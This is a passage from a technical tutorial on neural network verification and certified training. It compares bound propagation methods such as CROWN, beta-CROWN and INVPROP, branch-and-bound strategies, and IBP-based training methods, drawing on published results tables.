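Tuning can also recover some of the cancellation that forward mode loses. On the small network, it improves the forward lower bound on the output from −56 to −42.52, almost the −42 of the untuned backward pass. The best slope for the first neuron of layer 1 is 0.96. The forward pass still uses both of this neuron's lines, but at this slope their contributions to the output's lower function cancel, leaving only a constant. However, the lower bound on the first neuron of layer 2 loosens from −36 to −39.85, and the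 second neuron of layer 2 now looks unstable and needs a lower slope of 1.

### Reusing or recomputing bounds in branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a problem that the verifier cannot prove directly. The verifier usually picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's pre-activation is at least 0 and one where it is negative. The neuron is stable in both, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier bounds each subproblem, discards those with a positive lower bound and splits the rest again. The proof is complete when none remain.

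Every subproblem contains only inputs from the original box, so the pre-activation bounds of the original problem stay valid throughout. Recomputing them can make them tighter, since a split in one layer can narrow the intervals in later layers. Suppose a proof on the ten-layer network with 3,072 inputs takes 10,000 subproblems, each with one class difference to bound. The first layer's intervals are already exact, which leaves 8,000 hidden neurons with two bounds each:

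| Strategy | Hidden bounds | Final bounds | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute hidden bounds once | 16,000 | 10,000 | about 19,500r |
| Recompute them every time | 160 million | 10,000 | about 95 million r |

With the computation the first strategy uses, a verifier that recomputes everything could process only two subproblems. The gap is smaller if the verifier also tunes slopes. With ten steps per subproblem, and each gradient counted as two further passes, the final bound takes 30r, and recomputing multiplies the work per subproblem by about 300 instead of 9,500. The ratio also falls if the split is in a late layer, because the bounds for earlier layers don't change.

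De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, measured the trade-off on three CIFAR-10 networks with between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs. In both versions, the pre-activation bounds were the better of CROWN's and those of Wong and Kolter's method. The table gives averages over 100 properties per network, with a limit of one hour each:

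| Network | Time, recomputed | Subproblems, recomputed | Time, reused | Subproblems, reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 384.6 s | 56,824 | 329.5 s | 97,219 |
| Wide | 248.2 s | 15,750 | 230.3 s | 43,953 |
| Deep | 18.0 s | 490 | 11.4 s | 534 |

Reusing the bounds led to more subproblems on all three networks, nearly three times as many on Wide, but reduced the average time by 7% to 36%. The share of properties that timed out stayed the same. The time per subproblem fell by a factor of only about two to three, far less than in the ten-layer example. These networks are small, a graphics processor computes many hidden bounds at once, and the final bound came from an iterative solver that took much of the time in either case.

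De Palma and colleagues use that iterative solver for the final bound. A subproblem can need thousands of hidden bounds but only one final bound, so they compute each hidden bound with a single propagation and spend more computation on the final one. When they used plain propagation for the final bound as well, 66% of the properties timed out on Base, 84% on Wide and 53% on Deep. With the iterative solver, 20%, 10% and 3% timed out. Both versions used the same looser method for hidden bounds.

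Xu and colleagues found the same for backward passes. On the easy properties of the Base network, an older verifier based on linear programming took 522 seconds on average. Processing subproblems in large batches with untuned slopes took 587 seconds, so bounds that were fast to compute did not help on their own. With tuned slopes, the average fell to 94 seconds without batches and to 12 seconds with them.

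Recomputation also affects which neurons are worth splitting. De Palma and colleagues tried a branching rule that reduced the average number of subproblems on the Deep network from 15,443 to 13,573, but the time rose from 234 to 256 seconds. The new rule tended to split neurons in earlier layers, which left more hidden bounds to recompute after each split, work that a verifier avoids if it reuses its bounds.

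### Using the split constraints

After a neuron's ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, a backward pass still concretizes over the whole input box, including inputs that contradict that choice. Xu and colleagues give an example in which two neurons both receive x, which varies from −1 to 1, and the output is the first activation minus the second, so it is always 0. If a subproblem makes the first neuron inactive and the second active, only x = 0 fits it, but the pass bounds −x over the whole interval and returns a lower bound of −1. The pass cannot detect this, and there are no neurons left to split, so α-CROWN needs a linear programming solver to finish some proofs.

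β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, removes this need by adding the split constraints to the bound. If z ≥ 0 in a subproblem, then

f(x) ≥ f(x) − βz for any β ≥ 0,

so the backward pass may subtract β from the coefficient of z when it reaches that neuron. For a neuron with z < 0, it adds β instead. In the example, the first neuron is inactive, so the pass can bound −x + βx. With β = 1 this is 0 for every x, and the property f(x) ≥ 0 follows. The verifier tunes β by gradient steps together with the slopes, and a pass takes essentially the same time as before.

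Wang and colleagues tested the benefit of β by switching it off in their own code, with a time limit of three minutes. On the MNIST network CNN-A-Adv, β raised the share of verified images from 66.0% to 70.5% and cut the average time from 49 to 21 seconds. On CNN-B-Adv, it raised the share from 38.5% to 46.5%.

β-CROWN tunes the hidden bounds once, on the original problem. In a subproblem it changes only the interval of each split neuron, whose lower or upper end becomes 0. Wang and colleagues found recomputing the other bounds too costly for the models they tested, although their code supports it. They don't report timings for that choice, but they do compare tuned and untuned hidden bounds on the original problem. Tuning reduced the average time from 140 to 118 seconds on Base and from 91 to 78 on Wide. On Deep, where proofs take only a few seconds, it raised the time from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds.

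Hidden bounds can be worth a great deal of computation at the start, because thousands of subproblems reuse them. For fully connected MNIST networks with 100 or 200 neurons per layer, Wang and colleagues computed some of these bounds with a mixed integer programming solver, which took up to 80% of the time budget before any splitting began. They found this worthwhile for such small networks but impractical for larger ones.

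### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also split the input box into smaller boxes. If it reuses the old lines, the overall lower bound does not improve, because the lower function is the same in every piece and one piece still contains the corner where that function is smallest. To improve the bound, the verifier has to recompute the hidden bounds, or at least tune the slopes again, for each piece.

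Recomputation is also more effective here, because a smaller box narrows the intervals from the first layer onwards. Halving the range of both inputs of the small network gives four boxes. In one of them the first neuron's interval shrinks from [−5, 7] to [1, 7], so the neuron is stable. In the others the intervals are [−3, 3], [−1, 5] and [−5, 1], and the upper line's error at y = 0 falls from 2.92 to 1.5 in the first of these and 0.83 in the other two.

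The number of boxes limits input splitting. Cutting every input in half once gives 32 boxes for 5 inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image, so verifiers for image networks usually split neurons instead.

When a network has few inputs, recomputing bounds with a forward pass takes little computation. In the ten-layer network with 5 inputs, a forward pass and a final backward pass for one output together take about 11r per box. That is about 110,000r for 10,000 boxes, compared with 70 million r for the full backward method.

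With the same number of operations, the hybrid can therefore process roughly 640 times as many boxes, enough to divide each of the five inputs about 3.6 times as finely. The errors of the relaxation lines shrink roughly in proportion to the width of the box, so the full backward method would need to be several times tighter on a box of the same size to compensate. These are only operation counts, and a graphics processor may narrow the gap. The next method uses the backward mode and has measured results on small control networks.

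### Constraints on the output

Recomputing hidden bounds also helps when there is new information about the output. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) examines which inputs can lead to a given set of outputs. For a robot's controller, these inputs might be the states from which the robot hits an obstacle in the next step. The input region is then often the whole range of possible states, and hidden bounds computed from it alone are very loose.

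INVPROP uses the output condition to tighten the bounds on neurons. In the INVPROP paper's example, the input x lies between −2 and 2, two ReLUs receive x and x + 1, and the output is the sum of their activations. The output must lie between 1 and 1.02. The input region alone gives [−2, 2] for the first neuron, and the output condition alone only shows that it is at most 1.02. Together they give [0, 0.01], because the output is less than 1 when x is negative and equals 2x + 1 otherwise.

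The calculation resembles β-CROWN. Suppose that f(x) ≤ 0 must hold and the verifier wants a lower bound on a hidden pre-activation z. For any γ ≥ 0,

z ≥ z + γf(x).

The backward pass bounds the right-hand side, so it starts at the output even though z belongs to an earlier layer. The verifier tunes γ along with the slopes.

INVPROP sweeps through the layers repeatedly, using the tightest bounds found so far, because each hidden bound depends on the bounds of later layers as well as earlier ones. In a deep network, one sweep can cross about twice as many layers as the full backward method, because every pass starts at the output, and the total grows in proportion to the number of sweeps. For large networks, Kotha and colleagues suggest using output constraints only in layers near the output.

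INVPROP's gains were largest in control problems. On a system with two state variables, it and the earlier method ReBreach-LP each computed a region containing all states that lead to an obstacle ten steps later. ReBreach-LP, which splits the input region, took 43 seconds and returned a region 4,021 times as large as the true one. INVPROP took 18 seconds without splitting, and its region was only 1.46 times as large as the true one. Repeated sweeps tightened the hidden-layer bounds by about two orders of magnitude and reduced the region's volume by about four.

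On a quadrotor model with six state variables, ReBreach-LP with 15,625 partitions found a region of volume 0.064 in 662 seconds, and INVPROP found one of volume 0.0000249 in 214 seconds. The second region is about 2,570 times smaller by these volumes, although the paper gives the factor as 257.

Input splitting can also help INVPROP. For a small classifier that should recognise unfamiliar inputs, INVPROP took 3.8 seconds to enclose the set of inputs that the network treats as familiar, and the enclosing region was 4.39 times as large as the set. Splitting the input region into four boxes reduced this ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. A mixed integer solver without splitting took 1,562 seconds and reached a ratio of only 1.47, because the set is not convex and a single convex region cannot fit it closely.

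In robustness verification, the output condition is the assumption that a misclassified input exists. If the bounds then contradict each other, no such input exists and the proof is complete. The improvement from INVPROP was smaller here. Across four MNIST networks with 50 images each, α,β-CROWN verified 149 cases without INVPROP and 154 with it. The average time fell on three of the networks and rose on the fourth.

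Kotha and colleagues also tested an object detector with 167,000 neurons, using output constraints only for the last two hidden layers. Of the 116 cases that α,β-CROWN could not verify immediately, it solved 48 within five minutes. Adding INVPROP solved six more and sped up verification in almost all the solved cases.

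## Which mode suits training a network to be verifiable?

A verifier can take seconds or minutes on one image because the network no longer changes. During training the weights change at every step, so each image needs new bounds every time it is used. Zhang and colleagues trained their large CIFAR-10 networks with bounds for 2,880 epochs, which meant bounding an image 144 million times. The bounds must also be differentiable, because the optimiser uses their gradients to update the weights.

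In the ten-layer network with 3,072 inputs, an ordinary training step takes about 3r per image, including the gradient. The full backward method takes about 9,500r for the bounds alone and three times that with the gradient. The coefficient matrices stored for the gradient take about 0.48 GB per image, or 124 GB for a batch of 256. A single backward pass with nine rows needs 0.11 GB for the same batch.

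### Training with CROWN-IBP

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. If mᵢ is the score of the correct class minus that of rival i, this loss is

log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ)).

The loss rises whenever a margin mᵢ falls, so substituting lower bounds on the margins gives an upper bound on the loss over the whole box, which training then minimises. This does not require upper bounds on the margins, so CROWN-IBP carries only one coefficient matrix back through the network instead of two, which halves the work of the backward pass.

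Zhang and colleagues combine two lower bounds on each margin, one from IBP and one from the backward pass:

(1 − β) · IBP bound + β · backward bound.

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. Training starts with some ordinary epochs, and then the radius ε grows from 0 to its final value while β, the weight on the linear bound, falls from 1 to 0, so the method ends as pure interval training. A second weight, κ, on the ordinary loss controls the balance between accuracy on unmodified images and verified accuracy.

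IBP bounds are very loose on a network that has not yet adapted to them, and training on them alone can fail. The schedule therefore uses the backward pass at the start to keep the loss in a reasonable range. As the network adapts to intervals, the gap between the IBP and backward bounds shrinks almost to zero.

Once β reaches 0, training no longer needs the backward pass. This helps to explain why CROWN-IBP took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP, although nine margins would suggest a larger factor. The table compares total training times with the random-projection method of Wong and colleagues, using 50 random vectors. The last network ran on four RTX 2080 Ti cards and the others on one:

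| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest | 245 s | 371 s | 1,708 s |
| MNIST, wide convolutional | 1,032 s | 3,649 s | 160,794 s |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 1,407 s | 4,137 s | 51,145 s |
| CIFAR-10, large | 40,496 s | 91,288 s | not run |

CROWN-IBP also gave lower verified errors than IBP on the same large networks. The figures below are the best over three settings of κ. Those for Wong and colleagues come from their own paper and other networks:

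| Data and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.75% | 2.24% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% | 78.22% |

For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout instead of following the schedule, because linear bounds already did better than intervals at that radius.

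CROWN-IBP was more reliable too. Among eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255, with κ ending at 0.5, the median verified error was 75.59% for IBP and 74.69% for CROWN-IBP, but the worst network reached 97.93% with IBP and only 76.66% with CROWN-IBP.

### Loss fusion

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so the backward pass in CROWN-IBP has 199 rows and takes about 199r. For a layer of 65,536 neurons, the coefficient matrix needs 52 MB per image, or 5.2 GB for a batch of 100.

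Xu and colleagues avoid this by treating the loss as part of the network. Their technique, loss fusion, adds the exponentials and the sum to the computational graph, so that the graph ends in the single number

S = 1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ).

The rest works as in CROWN-IBP, except that IBP also supplies intervals for the margins and the backward pass starts from S with a single row. Each exponential gets an upper line through its values at the two ends of its margin's interval. It needs no lower line because S adds the exponentials with positive weights. The logarithm of the resulting upper bound on S is an upper bound on the loss.

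The computation falls from O(D_y r) to O(r). For Tiny ImageNet, the intervals and backward pass together take about 3r instead of 201r, a 67-fold reduction.

Fusion can also tighten the bound. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the margins over two rivals are x and −x. Bounding the margins separately gives a lower bound of −1 for each, and hence a loss of at most log(1 + 2e), or 1.86, although no input makes both margins −1. With fusion, the upper lines on the exponentials e^(−x) and e^x are 1.54 − 1.18x and 1.54 + 1.18x. The x terms cancel in the sum, giving a bound of log 4.09, or 1.41, which is the exact maximum of the loss.

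Xu and colleagues prove that fusion never loosens the bound if both methods use the same intervals for the margins. But in practice fusion takes these intervals from IBP, while ordinary CROWN-IBP gets its lower bounds on the margins from the backward pass. Because an exponential grows so fast, a wide interval can put its upper line far too high, which can make the fused bound looser than the ordinary one.

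The measured savings on Tiny ImageNet were somewhat smaller than the operation counts suggest. The table gives the time per epoch on four GTX 1080 Ti cards with 44 GB of memory in total, with the largest batch that fitted in brackets:

| Network | Ordinary training | IBP | CROWN-IBP without fusion | CROWN-IBP with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 22 s (3,600) | 57 s (1,100) | 4,344 s (12) | 98 s (600) |
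| ResNeXt | 22 s (3,200) | 59 s (900) | 5,581 s (12) | 119 s (500) |
| WideResNet | 98 s (600) | 371 s (200) | out of memory | 605 s (110) |

Fusion made training 44 to 47 times faster on the two networks that could run without it. With the batch size fixed at 100, CNN-7 used 4.2 GB in ordinary training, 7.1 GB with IBP and 10.6 GB with fusion, and it ran out of memory without fusion. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, fusion cut CNN-7's time per epoch from 56 to 33 seconds and halved its memory use.

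Fusion lowered verified error modestly compared with IBP, from 85.15% to 84.14% for the WideResNet on Tiny ImageNet and from 69.56% to 66.62% for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. It also made training possible on a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, where the verified error was 91.27%.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

If CROWN-IBP improves on intervals, one might expect still tighter bounds to do better again. Often they do worse. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with five relaxations, each time using one relaxation from start to finish. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified images against radius. The last two columns give verified accuracy after training, at radius 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

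| Relaxation | Tightness | Bound continuous in the weights | Sensitivity to the weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% | out of memory |

hBox works backwards through stable neurons but bounds every unstable one by the constants 0 and u. It is always at least as tight as IBP, yet it trained worse networks in all six comparisons. With a perfect optimiser this could not happen, because hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. The trouble therefore seems to lie in how training searches for the weights.

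Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the bounds. One is that a bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and consider the output max(0, x + w) + 1, where w is a weight. For w just below 0, CROWN's adaptive rule gives a lower line of slope 0, and the lower bound is 1. For w just above 0, the slope is 1 and the bound drops to about 0. The derivative on either side doesn't reflect this drop, so gradient descent can step across it and fail to get back.

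A fixed slope does not solve this problem. If two neurons both receive x + w and the output is the difference of their activations, slope 0 gives a lower bound of −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons become stable, and the bound jumps to the exact value, 0. IBP has no such jumps, and neither does DeepZ, whose parallel lines converge smoothly to the exact line as a neuron becomes stable.

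The other property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move by δ in a fixed direction, IBP bounds change piecewise linearly. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) also depends on δ, and each additional layer multiplies such fractions together. With three weight matrices and 100 neurons per layer, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. For CROWN-IBP, the maximum degree is 20,100 because its l and u come from intervals. Functions like these can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. These degrees are worst cases, and the actual functions may be much simpler.

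Jovanović and colleagues found jumps in the bounds of hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP on a trained MNIST network, and high sensitivity in DeepZ early in training. But their comparison of five methods is weak evidence that these faults hurt training, because every method except IBP has at least one of them. The other four methods also don't rank by how many faults they have. CROWN-IBP has both and still beat hBox, which has one, on CIFAR-10.

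A better test starts from IBP and changes one thing at a time. Before each ReLU, one version widens every interval by a constant amount. Another widens it by a varying amount that never exceeds this constant, so it is tighter, but its bounds jump. The table gives verified accuracy on MNIST:

| Largest widening | Continuous | Few jumps | 100 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
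| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |

The tighter version did better when there were few jumps, but when there were many large ones, training collapsed to about the accuracy of a network that gives every image the same label. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the existing relaxations. Removing one fault usually made the bounds looser or introduced another fault, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

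Zhang and colleagues had earlier suggested a different cause, that linear relaxations restrict the weights too much. They trained a small MNIST network with the method of Wong and colleagues while raising the radius to 0.3. The norm of one layer's weights stayed flat, then began to shrink at a radius of about 0.2, just as the verified error started to climb. When they trained with CROWN-IBP instead, the norm kept growing.

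At small radii such a restriction can be useful. One CROWN-IBP network trained at radius 0.1 had a verified error of 0.01% on its training images but 5.63% on new ones. An explicit penalty on large weights reduced the error on new images to 3.60%, close to the 3.67% of Wong and colleagues. This explanation and the one based on jumps and sensitivity may both be partly right.

The paradox also depends on the perturbation radius. Jovanović and colleagues tested only large perturbations. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched automatically for good training settings, including the final value of β. On CIFAR-10, high values worked best at radius 2/255, while values near zero were essential at 8/255. So the tighter bound is worth keeping to the end of training when perturbations are small. In the same tests, CROWN-IBP generally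 did better on CIFAR-10 without loss fusion, which supports the earlier caution about it.

### How the leading methods train and verify

Current methods mostly leave linear bounds out of training. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods are built on IBP. They make up for its looseness by combining it with adversarial examples, which an attack such as PGD finds during training:

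- **SABR** uses PGD to choose a smaller box inside the permitted region and runs IBP on that box only.
- **MTL-IBP** runs IBP on the whole region and takes a weighted average of the resulting loss and the loss on the adversarial example.
- **CC-IBP** averages the margins instead of the losses.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss and IBP gives an upper bound, so adjusting the weight in MTL-IBP and CC-IBP can move the training loss anywhere between the two. The resulting loss is no longer guaranteed to bound the worst loss over the full region, so the network has to be verified after training. The attacks also add computation. Each step runs the network and computes a gradient, which takes about 3r, more than the 2r of an IBP pass.

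*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a second network as a teacher. The teacher has the same architecture and learns from adversarial examples alone, which makes it more accurate but hard to verify. The student trains on the CC-IBP loss while also learning to match the activations of the teacher's last hidden layer. IBP also bounds how far the student's activations can move from the teacher's. De Palma reports significantly better trade-offs between accuracy and verified robustness, and attributes the success of loose bounds in training to their smoothness and continuity.

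For the final verification, Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the setting with the higher verified accuracy of the two they list for each method, all on CNN-7. Each cell shows accuracy on unmodified images, then verified accuracy:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
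| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At radius 2/255, CROWN-IBP beats IBP by about five points in verified accuracy and seven in ordinary accuracy, but SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly ahead of both. At 8/255, the four methods differ by at most one point in verified accuracy, and the best figure is only about two points above the result Xu and colleagues reached with loss fusion in 2020.

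These numbers are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is usual in the field. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

The result depends more on the verifier at smaller radii. For an earlier MTL-IBP network at 2/255, bounds alone verified 51.35% of images, and adding branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, branch and bound raised the share only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

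That extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. Verifying the selected CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 for SABR. Lowering the time limit to 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 and 227 hours and did not change the ranking of the best settings. During the search for settings, Kaulen and colleagues tried IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN, without branch and bound. They used each later method only on images that the previous one had failed to verify.
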